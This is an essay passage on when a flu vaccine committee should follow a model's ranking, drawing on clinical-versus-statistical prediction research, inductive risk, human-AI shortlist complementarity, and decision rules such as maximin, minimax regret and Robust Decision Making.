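Here *q*(1 − *q*) is the randomness that remains after using all the recorded facts, (*m* − *q*)² is bias, and *v* is noise. If *q* is 0.7, a rule that always gives 0.7 has a penalty of 0.21. A person who says 0.9 half the time and 0.5 the other half also averages 0.7, but has a penalty of 0.25.

Recht uses similar reasoning to argue that rules predict better than experts almost by definition. Once everyone agrees to score predictions by average success, the best prediction for cases with the same recorded facts is a statistic of that group. An expert can do better only by noticing something outside the record that predicts the outcome. Otherwise, any variation in the expert's forecasts for those cases is noise.

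The psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, then fitted a formula to each clinician's answers. In 26 of the 29 cases, the formula predicted the diagnosis better than the clinician it imitated. Each formula used only that clinician's usual way of weighing the test scores, so its advantage came from applying it consistently.

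Noise would also affect a choice between candidates A and B. Suppose their true expected values are 47 and 42, and an expert estimates each one without bias but with random error that has a standard deviation of 5 points. The expert will rank B ahead of A about 24% of the time. If nine experts make independent estimates and average them, this falls to about 2%, so noise is a much weaker argument against a committee that works this way than against a lone expert. But WHO's nine advisers look at the same evidence and meet to discuss it, so they are likely to share some errors, which averaging can't remove.

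### Why crude rules do well

A formula doesn't need carefully chosen weights to compete with experts. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared several ways of weighting the same predictors. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the outcomes, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Outcome | Human judges | Formulas imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
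|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The weights were random in size but always had the right sign, so a higher test score never counted against a student. Formulas using these weights did about as well as the formulas imitating the judges, or better. The gain from imitating a judge therefore came mostly from consistency, and the judge's particular weights added little.

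Equal weights do well because moderate changes in the weights barely change the order. If *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated and on the same scale, *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* still have a correlation of 0.80. Fitted weights also pick up chance patterns in the sample. Dawes estimates that they need 15 or 20 cases per predictor before they beat equal weights on new data. Fitted weights won in the psychiatric study, which had 861 patients and 11 predictors, but narrowly lost in the study of grades, which had 90 students and 10 predictors. By Dawes's estimate, the 26 observations of flu vaccine effectiveness mentioned earlier are enough to fit a weight for only one predictor.

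Even a single well-chosen number can be hard for experts to beat. When 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, they were right about 74% of the time on average. Predictions based only on the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities were right 80% of the time, and only nine officers did better. Crude rules aren't always best, though, since Grove and Meehl found across the 136 studies that fitted weights did better than simple sums of raw scores.

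Dawes concludes that experts are good at choosing which factors to consider but bad at combining them. On this view, flu experts should choose factors such as spread and antibody match, then let a formula combine them. FluEvoFormer's results fit this view, since a simple combination of those two factors accounted for most of its lead over WHO for H3N2. But the experts must still know whether each factor should raise or lower a strain's score, and even a sensible guess can be wrong, as it was for the 155E viruses, which escaped antibodies but grew slowly.

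### The broken leg

A committee that uses both a formula and its own judgment still has to choose between them when they disagree. Grove and Meehl argue that if a formula favours admitting a dental school applicant and the dean's committee favours rejecting the applicant, the school can't do both, so someone has to decide when the committee's view should prevail.

Meehl imagines a formula that gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. If the professor has broken a leg and is in a hip cast, anyone would override the formula. The override is safe because nobody doubts that the leg is broken or that the cast will keep the professor at home. When a parole board feels that a prisoner has changed, however, it is uncertain whether the change is real and whether it would prevent reoffending.

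Some facts about vaccines are this decisive. For example, manufacturers can't make a vaccine from a candidate virus that they can't grow, and they can find out whether it grows by trying. PREDAC's developers had much weaker grounds for departing from their rule in 2023.

In most studies, experts who can override a formula don't beat it overall, which suggests that they override it too often. In yes-or-no cases, the two scores differ only because of the overrides, so experts whose overrides were usually right would score higher than the formula. Suppose a formula gets 70 out of 100 cases right and an expert overrides it in 20. If the expert is right in 8 of those, the formula would have been right in the other 12, so the expert gets 66 right in total.

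Some of these overrides could still have been good. Suppose five of the 20 involved real broken legs and the expert got four of them right, while the other 15 came from weighing ordinary facts inconsistently and the expert got only four right. Keeping only those first five would raise the total to 73, better than the formula alone. Grove and Meehl accept this possibility and recommend a high threshold for overriding. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested it, though later field studies have examined overrides.

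People find too many exceptions to the formula, partly because almost every case has something odd about it. They are also more likely to remember a hunch that beat the formula than one that failed. Kahneman and Klein point out that people can't tell from confidence alone whether an intuition comes from skill. Meehl advised counting how often clinicians had been right when they said a case was different. Dawes suggests that clinicians write down their predictions in advance so they can't forget the failures.

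But the broken-leg standard is too strict for some rankings. Candidate A loses first place if the probability of the first future falls from 70% to 55%. Evidence can lower it that far if it is about 1.9 times as likely when that future isn't coming as when it is. Lowering the professor's 84% to 50% takes evidence more than five times as likely when the professor stays at home as when the professor goes out. When the top two options are close, ordinary evidence can reasonably change the choice, although a committee may misjudge how strong that evidence is.

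### Choices without a track record

Most of these studies concern predictions that experts make repeatedly, such as diagnoses and grades, and that the researchers could check. A government choosing an H5 pandemic vaccine has no past cases to check its choice against.

Probabilities matter even when a choice happens only once. Grove and Meehl imagine a prisoner whom a dictator forces to play Russian roulette once, with a choice of two revolvers. One has a single live round in its six chambers and the other has five. The prisoner should choose the first. But this example involves risk in Knight's sense, because the prisoner can count the bullets and work out the odds, which nobody can do under deep uncertainty.

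A better defence of the ranking is that experts lack a track record too. Kahneman, a sceptic of expert intuition, and Klein, an admirer of it, agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must contain reliable cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet these conditions, and some can spot a serious infection before blood tests detect it. People making long-term political forecasts don't meet them, and the experts among them have done no better than untrained newspaper readers.

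An adviser who attends both WHO flu meetings every year takes part in only 20 decisions in a decade. The feedback is slow and covers only the strains chosen. Advisers therefore get little practice at predicting which virus will spread, even if they are highly skilled at reading antibody tests, and nobody has had any practice at making that prediction for an H5 pandemic.

This weakens the case for trusting the expert, but it doesn't establish a case for trusting the model. Kahneman and Klein list what an algorithm needs: variables its builders have confidence in, an outcome they can measure reliably, a body of similar cases, benefits that justify the cost, and conditions unlikely to change so much that the algorithm becomes obsolete. A model ranking H5 vaccines for a future pandemic has no similar pandemics to learn from and no measured protection to check its scores against. Applying a rule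 consistently doesn't help if its weights have no relation to the outcome. Recht likewise says that if new outcomes are completely different from past ones, the clinician and the statistician are both stuck.

Dawes would answer that critics have no evidence that experts catch up with formulas on distant outcomes. Experts are less accurate on nearer outcomes, so they would catch up only if the formula's accuracy declined faster than their own. This argument is reasonable for a formula that has already beaten experts on similar, nearer outcomes, but a new model of H5 evolution has no such record.

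A formula can still help when the parties disagree about values. In 1974, Denver's police wanted a bullet that would stop attackers more effectively, while critics feared worse injuries. Two researchers asked the policymakers which effects mattered and had ballistics experts rate the bullets on each. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the effects equally, and the city council accepted the resulting choice. That bullet was better than the old one on every effect, so it would have scored higher under any set of weights. The ballistics experts could also judge bullets from known physical properties, whereas experts have no comparable way to rate a vaccine against a pandemic virus that doesn't exist yet.

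## The case for expert judgement with the ranking as one input

A committee can accept that formulas usually match or beat experts and still refuse to pick candidate A just because it tops the list. The case for treating the ranking as one input has four premises. First, experts know relevant things that nobody gave the model. Second, the choice involves values that the model's target leaves out. Third, a model can't measure how far its simplified world differs from the real one, so someone has to judge that. Fourth, a committee owes reasons to the people its choice affects.

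### Information the model lacks

In Meehl's example, the broken leg is enough on its own to override the prediction, but most private information is weaker evidence. For example, the confidential effectiveness estimates that WHO's advisers see might make them doubt the top-ranked candidate without ruling it out.

The more accurate the ranking, the stronger the committee's evidence must be to justify departing from it. Suppose the model's first choice is the best option four times in seven, its second choice twice in seven and its third once in seven, and only the best option has any value. The committee should then prefer the second choice to the first only if its evidence is more than twice as likely when the second is best as when the first is. To prefer the third choice to the first, it needs evidence more than four times as likely when the third is best as when the first is. For a more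 accurate model, with odds of 16 to 4 to 1, these thresholds would rise to four and sixteen.

Donahue, Immorlica and Lucier (2025), in *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information*, derive a similar rule for a hiring manager who has a noisy ranking and knows which applicants already have jobs. In their model, employed applicants are more likely to be good but less likely to accept an offer. The manager works out which group to favour, then takes the highest-ranked applicant from it, unless that person is too far down the list. As the ranking becomes more accurate, the distance down the list worth searching shrinks or stays the same.

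A high rate of overrides is not evidence of a bad model, because a better ranking can lead a hiring manager to pick the top applicant less often. If the manager favours people without jobs, a better ranking will more often place a strong applicant who is already employed first, and the manager will skip that person. The same could happen with a well-matched vaccine virus that is hard to manufacture.

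### How bad each mistake would be

Even a committee with no private information may care more about avoiding a season that overwhelms hospitals than about achieving the highest average protection.

Philosophers call this problem "inductive risk", the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. People should demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

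A simple version of this idea gives an exact threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a hypothesis is true, *a* the harm from acting on it if it is false, and *r* the harm from failing to act on it if it is true. Acting is better when (1 − *p*)*a* is less than *pr*, which means when:

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *r*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If acting wrongly is 99 times worse, it is 99%.

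The 55% threshold for choosing candidate A over candidate B comes from the same formula. If the first future arrives, B protects 15 percentage points fewer people than A. If it doesn't, A protects 18.3 points fewer than B on average. The threshold is therefore 18.3 / (18.3 + 15), or 55%. If the committee counts each point lost in the other two futures double, because hospitals would already be under strain, the threshold rises to 36.7 / (36.7 + 15), or 71%. The model's 70% probability for the first future is now below the threshold, so the committee should choose B even if it accepts all the model's predictions.

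One objection is that scientists should not do this weighing. Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, attributes this view to the philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin, who would leave the consequences of error to the people applying the science. On that view, modellers should report probabilities and leave the value judgements to committees. Rudner's answer is that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.7 has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.7. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends its conclusion on practical grounds for scientists who advise policymakers.

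Douglas answers more concretely that scientists risk error long before anyone reports a probability. In a 1978 study, Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years and looked for liver tumours. Pathologists examined the same slides from the female rats in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. In 1990, seven pathologists couldn't readily agree and settled the classifications by majority vote. Calling a borderline growth harmless risks weak regulation and damage to public health, while calling it cancer risks needless costs for industry. The 1990 count led Maine to relax its rules. An official who saw only that count couldn't have known how the pathologists had treated the borderline cases.

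Flu models involve similar choices. PREDAC recommends a new strain once its cluster passes 15% of viruses. A lower cutoff would cause more unnecessary vaccine changes, and a higher one would miss more new strains. Whoever set the cutoff had to decide which mistake to risk, and someone who sees only the recommended strain can't tell what they decided.

Supporters of formulas can reply that the committee should put its values into the score, as Denver did when it chose a police bullet. This is a good reply when members can agree on the weights before they know which candidate those weights favour. If they double the weight on bad seasons only after seeing A at the top, outsiders can't easily tell whether they are worried about hospitals or just prefer B. The argument from values is therefore often a reason to change the score for the next meeting, and a reason to override the current ranking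 only if nobody can recalculate it in time.

### The gap between the model and the world

Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, describe a hypothetical place where modellers know every flaw in their models and test simulations only against other simulations. Probabilities are well defined there, but they may not hold outside it. A model also can't assign a probability to something it can't represent. Many central banks used economic models with no financial sector before the banking collapse of 2007–08, and those models may well have ruled it out. Thompson and Smith call this kind of event a "Big Surprise".

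More data doesn't always improve a forecast. Forecasters can allow for errors in the starting conditions by running a model many times from slightly different ones. Errors in the model's equations are harder to handle, because forecasters have no obvious way to list all the alternative equations and give each a probability. In some systems, a slight error in the equations eventually makes forecasts badly wrong, even with perfect starting data. The February flu ranking was based on the assumption that each variant's growth advantage would stay constant for a year, and collecting more sequences wouldn't make that true.

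A committee's options for dealing with this depend on how often it can test the model. In what Thompson and Smith call "weather-like" tasks, forecasters use the same system hundreds of times and learn when to trust it. In "climate-like" tasks, they may make only one forecast, or the system may change so much between forecasts that they need a different model. An H5 pandemic is clearly climate-like. Seasonal flu is in between, with two decisions a year and models that researchers keep replacing. For climate-like tasks, Thompson and Smith write that until the outcome is known, "the ultimate arbiter must be expert judgement".

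Experts can use model results without taking them at face value. For example, 90% of climate model results for global temperature in 2100 fell within a certain range. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling in that range, which moved about 23 percentage points of probability outside it.

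A similar adjustment would nearly erase A's lead over B. If the committee reserves 23% probability for futures missing from the payoff table, and expects each candidate to do as badly in those as in the third future, A's lead falls from 5 points to 0.4. If the committee reserves more than 25%, B comes first.

Experts, too, lack a track record of estimating the chance of Big Surprises, but they may know enough about a model's flaws to correct it. Huddleston and colleagues knew they had few samples from Africa and South America, so they correctly expected subclade K to spread widely there despite their model's projection. PREDAC's developers had less success in 2023, when they bet against a dominant cluster because it had lasted so long. The first correction addressed a known gap in the data, while the second was a guess about the virus. Two cases don't prove much, but they suggest that a committee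 should give more weight to a member who can point to a specific flaw in the model.

Even the best available model can forecast too poorly to be useful, and should then be given no weight. Thompson and Smith worked with the START Network, a group of humanitarian charities that has 72 hours after an alert to decide whether to release money and how to allocate it. For heatwaves in Pakistan, forecasts are reliable enough several days ahead to guide that decision. For some other hazards, the researchers expect to find that forecasts add almost nothing, and would then tell the charities to rely on other information.

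### Reasons for the people affected

If the committee picks A and the second future arrives, the vaccine protects 20% of people instead of the 40% B would have protected. The scores, 47 for A and 42 for B, explain why A ranked first but not why the committee accepted a 30% chance of ending up with the worst of the three candidates. Thompson and Smith want a decision process that everyone involved would still accept whatever the outcome, and a score alone is unlikely to achieve that.

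An expert may be unable to explain a hunch, whereas anyone can state and check a rule that weights every factor equally, like Dawes's. A committee therefore has the same duty to give reasons whether it follows the ranking or overrides it.

### When a person and a model beat either alone

These premises give reasons to involve people, but they don't show that involving people improves the choice. Complementarity means that a person and a model together choose better than either would alone. Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, worked out when this happens in a simple case. A model ranks *n* options and passes the top *k* to a person, who picks one of them. They succeed only if the person picks the best option. If *k* is 1, the model makes the whole decision, and if *k* equals *n*, the person does.

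The researchers describe the mistakes of both the person and the AI model with the Mallows model, a standard formula for noisy rankings. It counts inversions, which are pairs of options that a ranking puts in the wrong order. Each extra inversion lowers a ranking's probability by the same factor, so rankings close to the true order are the most likely.

Take three options, where 1 is the best and 3 is the worst, and let each inversion halve the probability. The six possible rankings then have these chances:

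| Ranking | Inversions | Relative weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 8 | 8/21 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 4 | 4/21 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 4 | 4/21 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2/21 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2/21 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 1 | 1/21 |

The best option comes first in the top two rows, whose probabilities add up to 12/21. A person or model with this accuracy, working alone, is therefore right 57.1% of the time.

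Now let the model pass its top two options to an equally accurate person who has ranked all three independently. The model passes on options 1 and 2 with probability 12/21, and the person prefers 1 to 2 with probability 14/21. It passes on options 1 and 3 with probability 6/21, and the person prefers 1 to 3 with probability 16/21. In the remaining 3/21 of cases, the best option isn't on the shortlist. The chance of success is:

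(12/21 × 14/21) + (6/21 × 16/21) = 264/441 = 59.9%

The person corrects a wrong first choice by the model 20.0% of the time and rejects a right one 17.2% of the time, which leaves a net gain of 2.7 points.

The result reverses if the person anchors completely, taking the model's order as the truth and adding noise to it. The person then picks the model's first choice with probability 2/3 and its second with probability 1/3, whichever is better. The model's first choice is the best option with probability 12/21, and its second is the best with probability 6/21. The chance of success is:

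(12/21 × 2/3) + (6/21 × 1/3) = 10/21 = 47.6%

Donahue and colleagues prove two general results under the Mallows model. With a shortlist of two, an independent person and an equally accurate AI model always do better together than either does alone. A fully anchored person always does worse than the AI model alone, however accurate the person is, because they add random errors and no information. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) extends the first result to longer shortlists that leave out at least one option.

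Partial anchoring can also remove the benefit. Donahue and colleagues represent anchoring as the weight a person gives the model's order, from 0 (independent) to 1 (fully anchored). In the three-option example, the gain disappears at a weight of about 0.24, and at 0.5 the pair is right only 53.8% of the time. Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gave AI advice a weight of about 0.5 on average, and time pressure increased its influence. That weight describes numerical estimates, so it doesn't transfer directly to the formula for rankings, but it suggests that strong anchoring is common.

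Seeing the model's order isn't harmful in itself. A person who saw both complete rankings in the example and combined them perfectly would be right 59.9% of the time. The shortlist gives the same accuracy without anyone having to combine the rankings.

### Recording an order before seeing the model's

Committee members should write down their own ranking of the candidates before they see the model's. The secretariat could then give them the model's shortlist in alphabetical order, and each member could support the shortlisted candidate they had ranked highest. The alphabetical order matters because the proofs of a benefit assume that people ignore the order of the shortlist, an assumption that Song and colleagues say is "almost certainly not true in practice".

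*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, gives little direct support to the advice to form a judgement before seeing the AI's. Clinicians who made their own diagnosis first scored 82%, and those who saw the AI's first scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. The group that saw the AI's answer first did significantly better on final diagnoses and next steps. People also don't always defer to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong first opinion when it came from an AI as when it came from a colleague.

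A person and a model complement each other only when they are about equally good, which helps explain the clinicians' results. In the three-option example, a person who is right 57.1% of the time gains from the shortlist only if the model alone is right more than about 51% of the time. If the model alone is right more than about 61% of the time, the person choosing from the shortlist does worse than the model's first choice. In the trial, the AI alone scored 87% and clinicians without it scored 75%, so the clinicians' independent views had little room to improve on the AI's.

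The person's accuracy also matters more than the model's. Once a model nearly always puts the best option on the shortlist, making it more accurate adds little, but the person can still pick the wrong one.

A shortlist may also leave out the best option, which happens 14% of the time with three options. With ten options and the same noise, a shortlist of two misses the best one 25% of the time, and a shortlist of three misses it 12%. Donahue and colleagues assume that the person can't consider the full list, perhaps because it is too long. A flu committee can consider every serious candidate, so members could add a candidate to the shortlist if several of them had ranked it highly, although the proofs wouldn't cover that procedure.

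Shared data is a harder problem for flu committees, because WHO's advisers and the modellers study many of the same sequences and antibody tests. Suppose this leads the adviser to the same ranking as the model in half of all cases. The pair's success rate would then fall from 59.9% to 58.5%, halving the original gain. Writing down a ranking early prevents anchoring, but it doesn't make the adviser's ranking independent of the model's when both are based on the same evidence.

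A model can help more when the order it tends towards is partly wrong. Song and colleagues show that a person does better with a model that reverses the order of the worthless options, as long as it still puts the best one first. In the example, a model that tends towards the order 1, 3, 2 raises the pair's success rate from 59.9% to 62.6%, because the shortlist more often contains the best option and one that the person can easily reject. But a model that tends towards 2, 1, 3 lowers it to 49.0%, which is worse than the person alone. A committee therefore has reason to want a model that uses different data and assumptions from its own, but it needs a record of the model's past top recommendations to know whether those differences help.

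## The case for choosing an option that does acceptably in many futures

Candidate A tops the list because its expected value is 47, which depends on a 70% chance of the first future. Suppose nobody on the committee can defend the 70%, because there are no similar seasons to count or because experts with different models give different figures. On the third view, the committee then needs a candidate that will do acceptably even if the probabilities are wrong, but the list ranks candidates by how well they would do on average if the probabilities were right.

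The philosopher John Broome disagrees. *Climate Change Assessments*, by Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, quotes his advice to climate policymakers who lack firm probabilities: keep to expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values". If he is right, the committee should make its best guess at the probabilities and choose the top candidate as usual.

### Known and unknown odds

The best-known challenge to this advice comes from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND. Two urns each hold 100 balls, and every ball is either red or black. One urn has 50 of each colour, and nobody knows the mix in the other. A player wins $100 by drawing a ball of the winning colour. Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred to draw from the urn with the known mix, whether the winning colour was red or black.

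No probabilities can explain both preferences. A player who prefers the known urn for red seems to think the unknown urn has less than a 50% chance of giving red. Preferring the known urn for black as well implies the same about black, but the two chances must add up to 100%. Like Knight's business owners, the players are evidently responding to how much they know about the odds as well as to the odds themselves.

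Ellsberg tried these choices on leading decision theorists and gave them time to reconsider. One of them, the statistician Leonard Savage, gave answers that violated his own axioms, which imply that a rational person acts as if every event had a definite probability. Ellsberg (1961) observes in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that many people in such situations act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, though they don't expect the worst. A minority preferred the unknown urn, and Ellsberg thought them no less reasonable.

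Howard Raiffa, another of the theorists, argued against these preferences with a coin toss. Applied to the two urns, his argument is that players who may choose their colour can do so by tossing a fair coin. Their chance of winning from the unknown urn is then exactly 50%, whatever it contains, so they have no reason to avoid it. This works because bets on red and black are exact opposites, which vaccine candidates rarely are. Tossing a coin between A and C would protect an average of 45%, 27.5% and 22.5% of people in the three futures, which is no better than B in any of them.

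Caution about probabilities also differs from caution about outcomes. A committee that counts losses in bad seasons double, as in the earlier example, may trust the model's 70% completely and still choose B. Ellsberg's players can win $100 or nothing from either urn, so they are cautious only about the odds. Expected value can include caution about outcomes, through the payoffs, but not caution about probabilities.

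### Choosing without a single set of probabilities

The simplest rule that uses no probabilities is maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald adapted from game theory in 1950. The committee finds each option's worst payoff and chooses the option whose worst payoff is highest. Under minimax regret, which Savage proposed as an alternative in 1951, the committee finds the largest regret each option could cause and chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

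| | Worst payoff | Regret in first future | Regret in second future | Regret in third future | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 10 | 0 | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Candidate B | 25 | 15 | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| Candidate C | 30 | 30 | 5 | 0 | 30 |

Three decision rules lead to different choices from the same payoffs. Maximin leads to C, which protects at least 30% of people whatever happens. Minimax regret leads to B, which is never more than 15 points behind the best candidate. Expected value leads to A.

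Maximin and minimax regret both ignore probabilities, but only minimax regret considers what a cautious choice gives up. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains the difference for a planner who knows only a range for the effect of each of two treatments. Suppose the first treatment helps between 20% and 60% of patients and the second helps between 30% and 40%. Under maximin, the planner chooses the second because its worst case is better (30% against 20%). But the second could turn out 30 percentage points worse than the first (30% against 60%), while the first could be at most 20 points worse than the second (20% against 40%). Under minimax regret, the planner therefore chooses the first.

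Ranges like these are common in policy, and the economist Charles Manski has argued for using minimax regret with them. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, objects that analysts often get a single figure for a policy's effect only by making strong assumptions, when weaker and more credible ones would give a range. Manski (2021), in *Vaccination Planning under Uncertainty, with Application to Covid-19*, applied both rules to vaccination when planners were unsure how many people were susceptible, how well vaccines prevented illness and transmission, and what health risks they carried.

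A committee that can't defend one set of probabilities may still be able to defend a range of them. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for this case, maxmin expected utility. "Utility" is a measure of how good an outcome is, which in the running example is just the percentage of people protected. If *P* is the collection of probabilities that the committee takes seriously, the value of an option *f* is:

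*V*(*f*) = the lowest value of EU<sub>*p*</sub>(*f*) for any *p* in *P*

Here EU<sub>*p*</sub>(*f*) is the option's expected utility under the probabilities *p*. The committee chooses the option with the highest *V*.

Suppose the committee thinks the first future has a probability between 50% and 80%, and still considers the second future twice as likely as the third. A's lowest expected value is 38.3, B's is 40 and C's is 31, so the committee chooses B. If it narrows the range to between 60% and 80%, A's lowest value rises to 42.7 and B's to 41, so it chooses A. The members only need to agree on whether probabilities below 55% for the first future are believable, not on an exact figure. If they rule out no probabilities for any of the three futures, the rule becomes maximin and they choose C.

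Ellsberg suggested a compromise that takes a weighted average of an option's expected value under the best guess and its lowest expected value in the range. The weight on the best guess runs from 0 to 1, depending on the chooser's confidence in it. If the committee rules out no probabilities, A scores 47, B 42 and C 31.5 with full confidence in the best guess, and 10, 25 and 30 with none. A comes first when the weight is above 0.75, B when it is between about 0.32 and 0.75, and C when it is lower. Someone who picks A over B is therefore putting at least three times as much weight on the model's probabilities as on the worst case.

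### Robust Decision Making

Real decisions seldom involve only three clearly defined futures. In Robust Decision Making, a procedure that researchers at RAND developed around 2000, analysts build a much larger table of futures and learn from it. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) describes an early application by David Robalino and Robert Lempert, who studied whether governments that tax carbon should also subsidise energy-efficient technology.

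Analysts begin by defining the options, the goals, and a model that connects them. Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a technology subsidy and a combination of both. Their model simulated many energy users with different preferences. Each user's decisions changed the economy, which affected other users' later decisions.

Next, the analysts run every option through many futures. Robalino and Lempert could give some inputs a single value, such as 280 parts per million for carbon dioxide before industrialisation. For others they had only a range, such as 0 to 0.1 for how strongly economic growth responds to energy costs. They couldn't run every combination of inputs, so they used a search algorithm to find 1,611 combinations to represent the rest. Traditional scenario planners, by contrast, often write just two or three stories about the future.

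The third step is to find where each option fails. Robalino and Lempert identified the five inputs that mattered most to the choice, varied those while holding the others at their averages, and calculated each policy's regret. The combination could do better than the tax alone when energy users had different preferences and either the new technologies offered large increasing returns to scale or users could learn about them by adopting them.

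Robalino and Lempert introduced probabilities only after this, when they mapped which policy was better for different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy with these learning effects and increasing returns. The combination was better when both probabilities were moderate or high. A policymaker could use the map without an exact figure for either. The 55% threshold between A and B can be used the same way for a single probability.

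The analysts then search the full set of possible inputs for futures in which the provisionally favoured option does badly, use what they find to design better options, and run the analysis again. Designing better options is easier for a tax than for a vaccine, because anyone can propose a slightly different tax rate, but a flu committee must choose from viruses that laboratories have already isolated and can grow. The committee may be able to split, stage or delay its commitment, but it can't invent a candidate with B's results in the first two futures and C's in the third.

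Finally, the people responsible for the choice discuss the trade-offs. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, calls the whole process "deliberation with analysis" and illustrates it with the same mix of carbon taxes and subsidies. In the vaccine example, analysts using this process would tell the committee that choosing A over B gains 15 points in the first future but loses 20 in the second and 15 in the third. They would then ask whether the gain is worth it, rather than give the committee a ranking. Lempert and colleagues wrote in 2006 that the method "does not determine the best strategy", but they do recommend looking for robust options when uncertainty is deep. That recommendation is open to several objections.

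### When one extreme future decides

Under maximin, a single future can determine the choice, however unlikely it is. In the payoff table, C is the maximin choice only because of the third future, which the model gives a 10% chance. If the committee leaves that future out, the worst payoffs are 40 for B, 30 for C and 20 for A, so B becomes the maximin choice.

Adding a future can change the maximin choice even when all the candidates do badly in it. Imagine a fourth future in which a very different virus appears and candidates A, B and C protect 5%, 4% and 3% of people. Maximin now selects A because it protects one percentage point more people than B in a season when every candidate is nearly useless. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) repeats an old criticism that maximin is "unreasonably pessimistic", and recommends minimax regret when probabilities are hard to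 form. Minimax regret does better here. The largest regret in the fourth future is only 2 points, so B remains the choice.

Maxmin expected utility has a milder form of the same problem. Mogensen and Thorstad object that it gives the most extreme probabilities too much influence, since an option's score depends on only one set of probabilities and not on how the option does under the moderate ones. A committee can reduce this problem by excluding probabilities that nobody believes, but it then has to say what makes a probability believable.

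A supporter of maximin can reply that the worst case should sometimes decide the choice. If one option could lead to a catastrophe and another couldn't, a slightly better average may not make up for that risk. This is a good argument when the options' worst outcomes differ greatly, but it doesn't justify choosing A because its worst outcome is one percentage point better.

### Probabilities hidden in the list of futures

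A committee could avoid relying on extremes by counting the futures in which each option does acceptably, but the result depends on how the futures are divided. Suppose a candidate is acceptable if it protects at least 35% of people. B passes in the first and second futures and C in the second and third, so they tie. If an analyst splits the third future into two versions that differ by one unimportant mutation, C passes in three futures out of four and B in two. Splitting the first future instead puts B ahead, even though the vaccines and viruses are the same. Counting gives every future on the list equal weight, so the person who draws up the list is also setting the probabilities.

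Analysts might instead count sets of probabilities. The domain criterion, a 1966 rule that Lempert has described as an inspiration for robust choice, selects the option that has the highest expected value under the largest share of all possible sets of probabilities. In the payoff table that option is B, which ranks first under 52% of them, followed by C with 27% and A with 21%. But counting every set equally means giving each future, on average, a one-in-three chance. The committee would have rejected the model's 70% for the first future as unsupported and replaced it with 33%, which has even less support.

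Mogensen and Thorstad consider a possible reply, based on some philosophers' view that when evidence is incomplete, no single set of probabilities is correct, even for a perfectly rational person. On that view, giving weights to the sets in the range doesn't mean giving each one a probability of being true. But writers on deep uncertainty often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist. The reply also doesn't help with a count of futures, because exactly one of those will happen.

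Maximin and minimax regret don't have this problem, because splitting a future into two near-copies leaves the worst payoff and the largest regret almost unchanged. The committee therefore faces a trade-off between rules that depend on how analysts divide up the futures and rules that depend on the most extreme future they include. Robalino and Lempert's map avoids both difficulties because it shows which probabilities would favour each policy without weighting them, but the policymaker still has to judge which probabilities to believe.

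### An unchosen option that changes the choice

Regret depends on which other options are available. Suppose a manufacturer offers a fourth candidate, D, which protects 80% of people in the first future and nobody in the other two. D raises the best result in the first future from 60 to 80, so B's regret there grows from 15 to 35.

| | Largest regret without D | Largest regret with D |
|---|---|---|
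| Candidate A | 25 | 25 |
| Candidate B | 15 | 35 |
| Candidate C | 30 | 50 |
| Candidate D | – | 40 |

Under minimax regret, the committee switches from B to A, even though it rejects D and has learned nothing new about A or B. Under maximin, it still chooses C. D has an expected value of 56, so it would top the model's list.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes defend using regret because decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish later compared with the alternatives they had. This is reasonable to a point, since if D was available and the first future arrives, people will ask why the committee chose a vaccine that protected 35 points fewer. But using regret also lets anyone who can add an option influence the choice among the others. A supplier might submit an extreme bid to make its own moderate one look better.

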